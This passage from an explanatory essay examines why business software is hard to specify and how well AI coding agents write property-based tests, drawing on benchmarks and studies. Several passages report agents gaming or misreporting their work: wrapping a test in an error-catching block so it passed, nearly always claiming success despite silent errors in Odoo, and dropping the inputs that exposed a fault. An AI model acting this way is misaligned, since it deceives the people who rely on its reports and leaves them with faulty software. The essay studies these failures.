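Wei argues that these conditions affect more than testing. Some problems, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve, and Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Every task that is solvable and easy to verify will eventually be solved by AI, on this view. Wei lists five helpful properties:

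- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one solution takes seconds
- a computer can check many at once
- the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions instead of only accepting or rejecting them

The reasoning comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can learn more when the scores are fast and accurate. Andrej Karpathy makes a similar argument. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says the model must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and receive a reward.

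The improvement on MirrorCode fits this well, but the law is difficult to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and anyone can say that an unsolved task will be solved later. The C compiler is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment cannot separate the benefit of good tests from that of good examples. Compilers are easy to check, but they are also among the best-documented programs. Lattner believes that the source code of GCC and LLVM was in Claude's training data, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of it into Rust.

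MirrorCode's programs are open source, so models may have memorised their code. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did show signs of having memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain all the successes, though it may have raised the scores.

Yegon Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, distinguishes a task that a machine can check from a kind of task on which a model has had checkable practice. A model can practise on competition problems with known answers and then face a new problem for which nobody has the answer. It may do well, but its user has no automatic way to find out. Wei's argument is mainly about how models acquire a skill, so it cannot be used to determine whether a particular piece of work is right.

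Wei is also too optimistic about what is easy to check. One of his examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build. He says any layperson can quickly verify that such a site works. A layperson can see that photos load, but it is much harder to establish that a private photo stays hidden from every other account, or that nothing disappears when two people change the same album within the same second. Keles, whose essay Wei recommends, objects to treating verification as purely mechanical, because a person chooses which facts the machine checks, and two people would not write the same tests for the same system.

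## Why business software is hard to specify

Business software handles an organisation's routines, such as pricing, payroll, purchasing and expenses. Most of its calculations are easy, but it is hard to find out which calculation the organisation wants. Almost everybody agrees what sorting means, but two people testing a shop's checkout may disagree about what it should do, even if they start from the same one-sentence instruction.

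### Ten per cent off orders over £40

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to add an offer: "10% off orders over £40". One customer's basket contains items at £20, £15 and £10, which come to £45. A program that applies the offer to the whole basket charges £40.50. A program that applies it to each item separately charges £45, because no single item costs more than £40. With prices in pence, the two programs might look like this:

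```python
def by_basket(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    return total * 90 // 100 if total > 4000 else total

def by_item(prices):
    return sum(p * 90 // 100 if p > 4000 else p for p in prices)
```

Most people would read the offer the first way, but the second is an easy mistake in a system that stores every item as a separate order line.

A tester without a list of expected totals can still write properties. Two come to mind quickly, where `total` stands for whichever program is under test:

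```python
assert total(prices) == total(prices[::-1])
assert 0 <= total(prices) <= sum(prices)
```

The order of the items does not matter, and the customer pays something between nothing and the list price. Both programs pass on every basket, and so would a program that never gave a discount. A third property seems just as safe, namely that adding an item never lowers the total:

```python
assert total(prices + [extra]) >= total(prices)
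```

The item-by-item program passes this test and the basket program fails it. A basket of exactly £40 gets no discount, so it costs £40. Adding a £1 item raises the list price to £41 but lowers the total to £36.90 after the discount. Any basket with a list price between £40.01 and £44.44 costs less than a £40 basket.

The property therefore rejects the program the shop probably wanted and accepts the one that gives this customer no discount. But it also reveals something about the offer that is easy to miss in the original sentence, and the shop could respond in several ways.

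| Rule | £40 item | £40 and £1 items | £20, £15 and £10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% off the whole basket if it is over £40 | £40.00 | £36.90 | £40.50 |
| 10% off each item over £40 | £40.00 | £41.00 | £45.00 |
| 10% off the part of the basket above £40 | £40.00 | £40.90 | £44.50 |
| 10% off a basket over £40, but never below £40 | £40.00 | £40.00 | £40.50 |

The last three rules pass all three tests, but the shop might still prefer the first rule. Offers like this exist to persuade customers to buy one more thing, so the shop may not mind if somebody saves £3.10 by adding a £1 item. That depends on its profit margins and on how it wants customers to see the offer, so testing can't determine the answer. But the test can turn a vague instruction into a question that a shop manager can answer without reading code: should a customer with £40 of goods pay less after adding a £1 item?

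The right refund is also unclear if the first customer returns the £10 item. The shop might refund £9, which is what the customer effectively paid for it. But the other two items cost £35 together and would not have earned a discount on their own, so the shop might instead refund only £5.50.

### Wicked problems

The question of how to refund a partly returned basket may not come up until somebody proposes a discount that depends on the basket's total. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that a large class of problems is like this, with new questions emerging as people propose solutions. They wanted to explain why professions that had successfully paved streets and built sewers were struggling with poverty and crime. They called a problem *tame* if the task is clear and people can tell when they have solved it, as with solving an equation or finding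 a checkmate in five moves. They called most questions of public policy, such as where to build a motorway, *wicked*.

Of the ten features they listed, the most relevant to software is that nobody can fully state a wicked problem in advance, because what people need to know about it depends on the solution they have in mind. The work also has no natural end, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and many people are entitled to judge them, each according to their own interests and values.

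Rittel and Webber thought that the wicked part of mathematical optimisation was choosing the constraints and the measure of performance. Once somebody has chosen them, a computer can search for the best plan. The same is true of property-based testing, which can search for counterexamples only after somebody has chosen the properties.

Business software is only partly comparable to public policy, because its mistakes can be easier to reverse. Rittel and Webber stressed that every attempt at a wicked problem leaves lasting traces, since nobody can build a motorway just to see how it works. A shop, however, can withdraw a bad offer the next morning. Business software is sometimes harder to undo than that. One of Rittel and Webber's own examples was computerising an administrative process, which may make the work cheaper and easier but also makes the organisation harder to restructure afterwards.

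### Needs that appear in use, and people who disagree

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of programming into accidental ones, which better tools can remove, and essential ones, which are inherent in software. He thought the hardest single part of building a system was deciding precisely what to build. Clients usually don't know what they want in enough detail, and Brooks thought they could not specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

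A firm might ask for software that requires a manager to approve every expense claim. If each manager receives hundreds of claims for bus fares in the first week and starts approving them without reading them, the firm might then decide that only claims above £50 need approval. A more careful interview might not have uncovered this requirement, because it arose from the way people used the first version. Lehman described the same feedback between use and requirements in what he called E-programs.

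Brooks recommended building prototypes and growing systems in small steps. Coding agents make this much faster, so a shop can now try several versions of an offer in an afternoon. These trials help with anything people notice on first use, but they won't show what customers do with the offer over six months.

Trying out versions of a program also doesn't settle disagreements about what it should do. The shop's marketing department might require that every basket over £40 costs 10% less than its list price and every other basket costs the full list price. The finance department might require that adding an item never lowers the total. Each requirement is reasonable, but no program can meet both, because adding a £1 item to a £40 basket would lower the total from £40 to £36.90. A computer can find this contradiction, but somebody with authority over both departments has to resolve it.

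### Exceptions, changes and outside systems

Even when everybody agrees on a rule, the written version may be incomplete. A wholesaler's terms might give customers 30 days to pay, but the accounts clerk has always allowed one hospital 60 days because it pays slowly but reliably. A program that follows the written terms would send the hospital a demand for payment after 30 days.

Teams used to discover many such gaps while they worked. An article from the publisher O'Reilly describes how reviewers noticed edge cases, testers found paths that nobody had described, and senior engineers kept half of the real requirements in their heads. Agents remove much of this friction, so a team can have a plausible system before its members have agreed what it should do. The article gives no measurements, but the mechanism is believable. For example, the clerk would probably have mentioned the hospital to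 a programmer who spent a month in the office.

Rules also change, and the old version often still applies to old events. Britain raised its standard rate of value-added tax from 17.5% to 20% in January 2011. A shop that refunded a December purchase in February had to use the old rate, so the property "tax is 20% of the net price" would have rejected a correct refund. The property needs to use the rate in force at the time of the sale.

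*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) builds this difficulty into a benchmark based on the procedures of a large payments company. Agents have to search 789 documents, some of them outdated, and work out which rule governs each transaction. For example, an expired insurance policy may still cover an incident that happened while it was in force. While preparing the rules, Zhao and colleagues discarded passages whose conflicts they could not resolve. This was sensible for a benchmark that needs definite answers, but a company has to decide how to handle those passages too.

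Much of the behaviour that matters also happens in systems the programmer doesn't control. Suppose a checkout asks a card company to take a payment and the connection fails before the reply arrives. If the checkout tries again, it may charge the customer twice, but if it gives up, it may have taken money for an order it never recorded. The right response depends on how the card company treats repeated requests. A test usually replaces the card company with a simple stand-in, so it checks the program only against the programmer's understanding of the real service.

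A mistake can also pass through several systems without causing an error. In one task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary office applications, the agent has to approve an expense claim in the personnel system, enter the bill and payment in the accounting system, and record the finished task in the customer database. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 16 of the 20 points but entered a wrong date and did not detect the mistake. A wrong date can be correctly formatted, so software that checks only the format will accept it. Across the benchmark, agents scored between 23% and 44% on individual checkpoints but fully completed less than 4% of the tasks.

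### Rules with no shorter description

Sorting has a short specification because the purpose of sorting is simpler than the method. Some business rules have no simple purpose behind them. Brooks contrasted programmers with physicists, who can expect to find unifying principles under complicated phenomena. Much of the complexity in software is arbitrary, because it comes from institutions and systems that different people designed. Delivery charges are a typical case:

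```python
def delivery_charge(region, weight_kg, staff):
    if staff:
        return 0
    if region == "islands":
        return 1450 if weight_kg > 20 else 950
    return 795 if weight_kg > 30 else 495
```

The 20-kilogram limit might come from a ferry company's price list, the 30-kilogram limit from a courier's contract, and free delivery for staff from a promise somebody made years ago. As with FizzBuzz, a complete set of properties would repeat the program, probably including any price the programmer had misread.

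We can still test weaker properties, such as that the charge is never negative and that a heavier parcel never costs less to send to the same place. But a program that charges £5.90 for a light parcel to the islands instead of £9.50 can satisfy both. A few example tests that someone other than the programmer copies from the price list are more useful here than random inputs. A better solution may be to keep the charges in a table that the program reads and the business approves, which leaves very little code to test.

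Businesses can also choose to simplify their rules. Brooks recalls that in the 1950s and 1960s, study after study found that companies would not use ready-made programs for payroll or stock control because their requirements were too specialised. By the 1980s such programs were widely used, although they had changed little and business needs had, if anything, grown more diverse. Brooks attributes the change to cheaper hardware. A company buying a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program, but one buying a $50,000 machine could not, so it adapted its payroll procedures to the ready-made program.

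Some of the difficulty therefore comes from exceptions that a firm could give up. Coding agents may weaken the incentive to drop them, because they make custom code cheap again. Someone will still have to describe each extra exception and check that it works.

### Agents in a simulated company

Researchers running an experiment can remove most of these difficulties by deciding for themselves what the company wants. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) did this in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* with a fictional company in Odoo, an open-source system for managing a business's sales, stock, manufacturing and staff. They gave an agent written instructions and a rulebook. In one task, one customer wanted 40 ergonomic chairs and another wanted 30, each with a deadline and a budget. The agent had to use existing stock or arrange production, keep a gross margin of at least 25%, minimise costs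 and leave list prices unchanged.

The agent wrote and ran its own scripts. It had access to the database and a few basic examples, but no full documentation. After each attempt, an automatic checker compared the database with a description of the correct final state to determine whether the agent had met the constraints, found the best solution, linked related records and followed the rulebook.

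With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent reliably scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest vendor. Ivanov and colleagues then tested Claude and GPT-5 on 20 tasks of increasing difficulty, and performance broke down as they added constraints. On medium tasks and some hard ones, the agent found workable plans that cost more than necessary. On the hardest tasks, it failed to meet the constraints. GPT-5's plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it made more mistakes operating Odoo.

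Several of the failures produced no error message:

- The rulebook allowed orders only from American vendors. The agent looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the vendors' names, although Odoo also stored each vendor's country.
- The agent had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It assumed that they must be in a fridge, searched for a storage location that did not exist, and concluded from the empty result that somebody had already thrown them away.
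- A holiday request had to cover consecutive days, but the agent split it up.
- In complex purchasing tasks, the agent read the rules on margins and delivery times correctly and then failed to apply them.

The agent nearly always reported success, which Ivanov and colleagues attribute to the feedback it received. A misspelled field name causes an error that the agent can see and correct, but Odoo will accept an order from the wrong vendor.

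These failures differ from the discount problem, because the company's wishes were clear. One property would have caught the vendor mistake:

```python
assert all(order.vendor.country == "US" for order in new_orders)
```

The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens without business-level checks than of any limit on writing them. It was also small and used models from 2025.

Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, followed it with 300 Odoo tasks and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They worried that a task's instructions and its checker might describe different tasks. In an older benchmark, an agent that did nothing had passed 38% of the airline tasks. Rana and Ivanov therefore wrote each type of task as a set of mathematical constraints and an objective, used a solver to find the best possible result, and generated the instructions, starting data and checker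 from the same description.

Ten experienced practitioners contributed about 40 hours of interviews and reviews in total, which produced 29 reusable patterns of work. This is surprisingly little expert time for checkers that apply more than 120 checks to an average hard task. The checkers also accept different plans, so if two suppliers offer the same goods at the same price and speed, the agent may choose either.

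The coding agents solved 70.5% of the easy tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 22.3% of the hard ones. Across all the agents, including those that operated Odoo through its screens, 25.9% of attempts met every constraint and 17.4% also reached the best possible result. Attempts that met every constraint were usually close to the best result, so the agents' main problem was violating constraints rather than making poor trade-offs.

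Rana and Ivanov point out that their descriptions may omit a business rule, in which case the instructions and the checker will match but both be wrong. They also left out negotiation, unwritten managerial judgement and anything whose success can't be seen in the final database. Their instructions are more explicit than many real requests. Their result shows that experts can quickly formalise a good deal of purchasing and manufacturing work, but they chose that work partly because it is suited to formalisation.

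More recent models score higher on the payments benchmark, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Zhao and colleagues reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5 completed 64.0% of the tasks and GPT-6 Sol 61.3%. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts on only 40% of the tasks.

This benchmark checks intermediate states as well as the final result. Suppose an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. A $60 payment breaks the rule immediately, even if a later refund restores the balance. Four runs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached their goal after breaking such a rule and repairing the balance, so a test of the final state alone would have passed them. Opus 5 broke a rule of this general kind in 4% of its runs. Most of its other failures were unfinished or incorrect results.

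Zhao and colleagues also varied the information DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received at the start. Normally it had to find the relevant documents and question a simulated customer, and it completed 43.3% of the tasks. The figure rose to 50.0% when the researchers gave it the right documents, and to 70.0% when they instead stated all the customer's facts and wishes in the opening request. For this model, finding out what the customer wanted was a bigger obstacle than finding the company's rules. Real customers are probably harder to question, because simulated ones have settled answers.

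### Rules that a business can state exactly

Business software also has some unusually strong properties. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction takes from one account what it adds to another, so the balances must always add up to zero if credits count as negative. In a stateful test, this is an invariant that takes a few lines:

```python
@invariant()
def books_balance(self):
    assert sum(self.ledger.balances()) == 0
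```

Payments and permissions have similar rules. A shop should never refund more than the customer paid, and repeating the same payment request should not charge the customer again. Employees should not be able to approve their own expense claims, and customers should not see each other's orders. These rules hold whichever discount the shop prefers, and breaking them tends to be expensive. They are still incomplete, because the books will balance even if the checkout charged £45 when it should have charged £40.50.

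Routine data handling also has properties that are easy to specify. In a blog post, the privacy company DataGrail accepts that in much corporate programming, most of the problem is finding out what people want. But it observes that most of this code creates, reads, updates and deletes records, and it suggests seven properties that need very little thought. For example, reading a record twice should give the same result, and undoing an update should restore the old data.

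These tests found two faults in a small contact list program. An address containing a comma broke the storage format, which was a simple programming mistake. The program also crashed on names with fewer than two parts. Fixing that crash requires deciding what to store for a person who has only one name, so even a test written with little thought can reveal a missing requirement.

Income tax is a harder case, because few people can say what the correct result of a complicated tax return is. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) starts from the principle that American courts follow earlier decisions, so the right outcome for one person depends on how the law treats similar people. A specification can therefore use metamorphic relations to compare taxpayers with each other. For instance, if two families are identical except that one has an extra qualifying child,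 that family's child credit should not be smaller.

The researchers took such relations from the tax authority's forms and guidance, including those on credits for low earners, children and education. They then used these relations to search an open-source tax program automatically for wrong results, and used machine learning to produce short explanations of the faults.

These relations need as much care as the discount property. The relation mentioned earlier, that a higher income never lowers the tax, fails for some low earners in the United States because their tax credit at first grows with their earnings. A low-paid worker who earns more can therefore owe less tax or receive a larger refund. This exception, at least, is explained by a published rule.

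*Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for turning published rules of this kind into executable specifications. Each paragraph of a law has its own matching code, so a lawyer and a programmer can compare the two. Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. In most programming languages, the programmer has to merge them into a single chain of conditions, which no longer resembles the law. Catala uses *prioritised default logic*, in which a general rule applies unless an exception with higher priority overrides it. If parliament adds an exception, the programmer can add the matching code and leave the general rule unchanged. The language's designers also proved that their translation of Catala into a simpler language is correct.

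The programming language Catala works well for legal rules that have no shorter description. People write the rule once, in a form close to the original text, and generate the program from it instead of writing a second copy as a test. Somebody who knows the law still has to check each paragraph against its code. Catala covers only the parts of the law that consist of calculations, so it can't determine what a statute means by "reasonable".

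A shop's discount isn't set by statute, but the shop could write its offer in the same form, as a general rule followed by exceptions. The rule would be 10% off baskets over £40, and the exceptions would be the ones the manager has decided on, starting with what happens when a customer returns an item.

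## How well AI agents write properties

After a manager has settled every exception to a discount, somebody still has to write the properties and the generators. Many of the programmers interviewed at Jane Street said that writing specifications slowed them down. An AI agent can do this work in minutes. Agents have found real faults this way in documented software written by people, but they are much worse at testing their own new programs.

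### From documentation to bug report

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built the agent behind Agentic-PBT, the set of instructions mentioned earlier. It runs on Claude Code and takes a Python module, file or function as its target. It then works through six steps:

1. It finds out what kind of target it has.
2. It reads the code, the documentation and any other code that calls the target.
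3. It proposes properties, but only ones that the code claims to have.
4. It writes each property as a Hypothesis test, with a generator for the inputs the code expects.
5. It runs the tests. For each failure, it checks whether the failure is repeatable, whether real callers could supply that input, and whether the code ever promised the property. After a false alarm, it rewrites the test and tries again.
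6. It writes a report with the failing test, a short script that reproduces the fault and, if possible, a fix.

One target was `slice_dictionary`, a function in a library for Amazon's cloud service. It splits a dictionary into chunks, so putting the chunks back together should give the original dictionary. A test for this might look like:

```python
@given(st.dictionaries(st.text(), st.integers()), st.integers(1, 10))
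def test_chunks_rebuild_the_dictionary(data, size):
    rebuilt = {}
    for chunk in slice_dictionary(data, size):
        rebuilt.update(chunk)
    assert rebuilt == data
```

The function returned the first chunk repeatedly. Splitting `{"a": 1, "b": 2}` into one-entry chunks, for example, returned `{"a": 1}` each time, so a dictionary rebuilt from the chunks had no "b". The library's developers accepted a fix.

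The agent also has to check the tests that pass. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a run in which the agent wrapped a whole test in a block that caught errors, so the test passed. When the agent reviewed its work, it noticed the block, removed it and found a bug.

### How many of the reports were real

Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent examined 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages and produced 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand and judged 28 (56%) to be real faults, 16 of which they considered worth reporting to the developers. The 50 came from the 80% of reports that Claude had ranked highest, so the share of real faults among all 984 may be lower. Claude then ranked the reports again using better criteria, and 18 of the 21 with full marks described real faults.

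Each report cost about $5.56 in model fees, but judging the reports was harder. The two people who checked the sample agreed only weakly before discussing it, even though each report included a failing input. In a later round, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to review the most serious candidate bugs, which took an average of an hour per bug, and then reviewed the ones that passed. An hour of an expert's time normally costs much more than the model fees for a report.

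Some false alarms came from properties that seem obviously true. For example, the agent tested whether the `easter` function in the date library python-dateutil always returns a Sunday. For the Julian calendar it sometimes doesn't, and the maintainers said they had intended this. In 2024, Orthodox Easter fell on Sunday 5 May, which is 22 April in the Julian calendar. The function returns 22 April, but Python treats every date as a modern calendar date, and in that calendar 22 April 2024 was a Monday.

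Another false alarm involved `LookupDict`, a class in the requests library. The agent tested it as an ordinary dictionary because its name suggests that it behaves like one and it is technically a kind of dictionary. But a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was never meant to work that way. In both cases the agent had followed its instructions and found evidence for the property, but the evidence was misleading.

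### Databases, compilers and a job scheduler

Python libraries are fairly easy to test because a test can call their functions directly. Naziri and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 almost the same instructions and tried it on ten programs of five kinds: deep learning libraries, engines that run language models, databases, compilers and system software. The last three kinds take input written in a particular language, such as a database query or a C program. The researchers wrote a little code to run these programs and return their output, and the agent wrote all the generators and properties.

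One program was cronie, which runs jobs at the times listed in a file called a crontab. According to its manual, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day, starting on Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules and compared it with the times that one of cronie's own tools predicted. For a period that started on a Sunday, the tool also listed midnight on Monday, when the job should not run.

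The researchers reported 180 faults to the programs' developers, with these results:

| Developers' response | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed, and new | 65 |
| Confirmed, but somebody else had reported it first | 44 |
| No decision yet | 68 |
| Rejected | 3 |

The 65 new faults came from all five kinds of program, and developers have fixed 23 of them. The 44 duplicates are also evidence that the agent can find real faults, because each became public only after the knowledge cutoff of the model that found it.

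The developers rejected only 2% of the reports, but the agent's own error rate was much higher. Before the developers saw the reports, another AI agent had discarded apparent false alarms, and the researchers had read and reproduced every failure they reported. When the researchers sampled 30 failures straight from the tests, only nine were real. This small sample suggests that filtering out false alarms matters at least as much as the testing.

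The property came from documentation in 78% of the tests and from the program's own code in another 14%. For the engines that run language models, the share from code was 38%. These percentages are approximate, because a model identified the sources, and a second model chose the same source in only three quarters of the cases they both labelled. Properties taken from the code are riskier because they may describe what the program does instead of what it should do.

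Some documented properties were hard to test because of low *observability*, which means that a program's output reveals little of its behaviour. For example, the manual explains how to tell whether a line in a crontab is a job or a setting, but cronie doesn't report how it has read a line. Cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, so to find out, the agent wrote 1,000 of them and then added the line in question. Cronie would report an error if it read the line as a setting and accept the file if it read the line as a job.

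The trick works only because the model had information about a limit unrelated to the property. Without such information, an agent may be unable to check even a rule that is clear in the manual.

### Faults that agents miss

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many faults an agent misses, which a count of confirmed faults can't show. It plants 365 faults in 40 Python libraries, arranged into 100 problems. The agent receives the faulty library, its documentation and its existing tests, which all pass despite the faults. The agent gets credit for a fault if a test it wrote fails on the faulty library and passes once that fault is removed.

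Each model was tested with two prompts. An open-ended prompt asked for a test that fails on the current library and would pass once the library was fixed. The other required the agent to use Hypothesis, described common kinds of property, and asked for at least five tests covering the documentation. The table shows the average share of planted faults that five of the nine models found.

| Model | Open-ended prompt | Property-testing prompt |
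|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Opus 4.8 gained almost 42 points because it had taken the open-ended request literally. Under that prompt, it found at least one fault in 97% of the problems but usually stopped there, and it found all the faults in only 12%. A shorter prompt that required Hypothesis and full coverage of the documentation, without explaining the kinds of property, worked just as well for this model. Evidently, Opus 4.8 could already write properties, and the prompt only had to specify how much to test. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained another 7 points from the explanations.

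Under the property-testing prompt, most of the failures that Jing and colleagues examined were failures to generate the right input. In 31% of them, the range of values was wrong. In another 31%, the agent had filtered out the very inputs that trigger the fault, using Hypothesis's `assume` function, which discards an input if a condition is false. The same mistake in a sorting test would look like this:

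```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    assume(len(set(xs)) == len(xs))
    assert Counter(my_sort(xs)) == Counter(xs)
```

The property can catch a function that loses duplicates, but the `assume` line discards every list that contains duplicates. An agent can also introduce this mistake partway through its work. Naziri and colleagues describe a session in which the agent reported a failure in PyTorch and then stopped generating the inputs that caused it, so its final test no longer revealed the fault.

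Example tests and property-based tests have different weaknesses, so they complement each other. No agent used Hypothesis under the open-ended prompt, so all the tests written under that prompt were example tests. Sonnet 4.6 reliably found 87% of the faults with its property-based tests, and 95% when these were combined with its example tests. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on a very small scale. Of 16 faulty programs, each kind of test caught 11, and together they caught 13.

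These percentages don't estimate how many ordinary faults an agent would find. Jing and colleagues chose faults that a property can expose but the library's own tests miss, and they dropped or redesigned problems that two reference models had solved completely. They also didn't test newer models such as Opus 5.

### Writing a wrong program on purpose

A correct property can still be too weak to catch many bugs. *Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROBE, a system that uses two agents to strengthen properties. One agent writes a test that the real program passes, and the other tries to write an incorrect program that also passes. If the second agent succeeds, the first has to strengthen the property. They repeat this a limited number of times.

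Suppose one agent writes properties for a sorting function and a second agent looks for incorrect programs that satisfy them. If the first property only requires ascending order, the second agent could write a program that sorts the list and drops the last element. The first agent then has to add the property that the output is a permutation of the input. Writing one bad program is easier than thinking of every missing requirement.

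On 82 functions, the tests Qwen3-Next-80B wrote by itself killed 68% of the mutants, and the tests it wrote with PROBE killed 78%. Tests from Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5 killed 71%. Without the attacking step, PROBE's scores fell by 7 to 12 points, depending on the model. Li and colleagues also reported 56 faults in widely used libraries, and developers confirmed 45 of them.

Claude Code's properties were at least as accurate as PROBE's. In a manual check of 20 tests from each system, all of Claude Code's were correct and one of PROBE's was wrong. The wrong test was for the `compare` function in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. According to the documentation, `compare` returns "<" if a is less than b, so PROBE's test required x² to rank below x³. But the function compares broad rates of growth and puts all positive powers of x in the same class, so "=" was the correct result.

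An attacker can't correct this kind of mistake if it relies on the same documentation to decide which programs are wrong. PROBE makes a property stricter, but the property may still express the wrong requirement.

### Asking for a technique by name

In September 2026 a programmer tested whether simple instructions about testing help agents write better software. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to implement Zstd, a compression format with a published specification, in Rust. The 26 versions of the prompt differed only in a short addition, such as "Use QuickCheck" or "Use property-based testing", which one version omitted. Another four conditions gave the agent a *skill*, a file of reusable instructions. Each condition had 160 runs, half at medium reasoning effort and half at a much higher setting. The main measure was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

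No condition scored much higher than the others, and agents given no advice about testing scored above average. Agents asked to use property-based testing scored slightly higher than those given no advice, but so did agents given the joke instruction "Make no mistakes", so the exact order means little.

Naming a technique helped so little because the agents barely used it. They mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway and added a token use of the requested tool. All the agents told to use QuickCheck did, but in 63 of the 160 runs they checked only one property. Their inputs were often completely random bytes, which a Zstd decoder rejects almost immediately. Agents told to use differential testing never built two full implementations. When they wrote something twice, they wrote it the same way both times and repeated the fault.

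Many tests also used inputs that were too easy. Zstd stores some of its bits in reverse order, and agents often forgot to reverse them. Their tests missed this because the test data was a palindrome, as in this simplified example:

```python
assert reverse_bits("0110") == "0110"
```

A function that returns its input unchanged passes a test of bit order if the test string is a palindrome. Only one in 16 eight-bit strings is a palindrome, so a random string would probably have exposed the fault, provided that the test checked for the correct order. In one run the agent had listed the bit order as a risk and worked out the right behaviour separately, but it still tested the code with a palindrome.

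In the condition that asked for fuzzing, only ten of the 160 runs generated random inputs with a valid structure, but five of those ten found real faults.

Agents seem to test their own work just as loosely when nobody asks them to use a particular technique. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs in which six strong models repaired existing projects. The agents' test files contained substantially more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. A printed value can't make a test fail, so the agent has to spot any error in the output. *EGSS* (2026) reports that agents tested their own repairs in 440 of 500 runs, and that 157 of those 440 repairs were still wrong.

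### Why the results differ

The successful studies and the Zstd experiment measured different things. Naziri and colleagues tested 742 features and found 65 new faults, which is a good result even though most features yielded none. People also removed the false alarms before the count. A Zstd implementation has to be entirely correct, so a single missed fault makes the run a failure.

The agents also had different goals. In the bug hunts and in PBT-Bench, testing was the whole task, and the better prompts told the agent to work through the documentation. In the Zstd experiment, agents had to produce a working program, and testing was an extra demand. Longer instructions did not solve this, and one skill of more than 20,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) mostly raised the cost. The highest score came from a few sentences written by the experimenter that told agents to look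 for likely mistakes and avoid inputs that all fail in the same way, though agents ignored parts of these instructions.

The most important difference is probably who wrote the code. An agent testing an established library can look for places where the existing documentation and code disagree. When the agent has just written the program itself, its own understanding of the task has already shaped the code. The Zstd agents had an independent specification, so a lack of documentation can't explain their results. But they had already interpreted that specification to write the program, and their tests often relied on the same interpretation or avoided the difficult parts.

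### One misreading in both program and property

Suppose that an agent reads the shop's offer, "10% off orders over £40", as a discount on each item over £40. It writes the item-by-item program from the previous section, and then it writes this property, with prices in pence:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 10000)))
def test_cheap_items_get_no_discount(prices):
    cheap = [p for p in prices if p <= 4000]
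    assert total(cheap) == sum(cheap)
```

The program passes for every possible basket, but the program the shop wanted would fail, because it gives a discount on items at £20, £15 and £10. More random inputs or a better generator won't help. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that a perfect mutation score doesn't help either, because the tests may still assert the wrong business rule.

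If an agent writes both a program and its properties from the same reading of a request, their agreement is no evidence that the reading was right. Sion and April (2026) formalize this *circularity problem* in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. In the notation used earlier, let W be the input-output pairs that the user wants, and let R be the pairs that the agent believes the user wants. A competent agent writes a program P with P ⊆ R and properties that accept the set S = R. Then P ⊆ S, so every test passes, however much R differs from W.

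Suppose an agent misreads one request in ten. If a second author writes the properties and misreads requests just as often but independently, both will misread about one request in a hundred. If the properties instead follow the agent's reading, all ten misreadings per hundred requests will go unnoticed. Real cases probably fall between these extremes, because an ambiguous sentence tends to mislead everyone in the same way. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had developed independently tended to fail together.

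*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how common the problem is in engineering calculations. It examined a set of failed programs along with their authors' own checks. In 28.5% of these cases, the program shared an unvalidated assumption or an error with the reference calculations meant to check it.

Not everyone considers this a serious risk. In *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, a talk for the testing company Antithesis, Keefer (2026) calls properties written by a model "almost pure upside". At worst, Keefer argues, people lose some time investigating a property that doesn't need to hold, and clarify their specification as a result. This is reasonable for properties that fail while somebody is supervising the agent, but a shared misreading produces a property that passes, so nobody investigates it.

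Pierce argues for combining agents with property-based testing, but warns, "We do not want AI tools writing specifications all by themselves!" Agents can still suggest properties, write generators and search for counterexamples, as long as something outside the agent's own reading of the task determines what counts as right.

### Separate contexts, independent sources and properties written first

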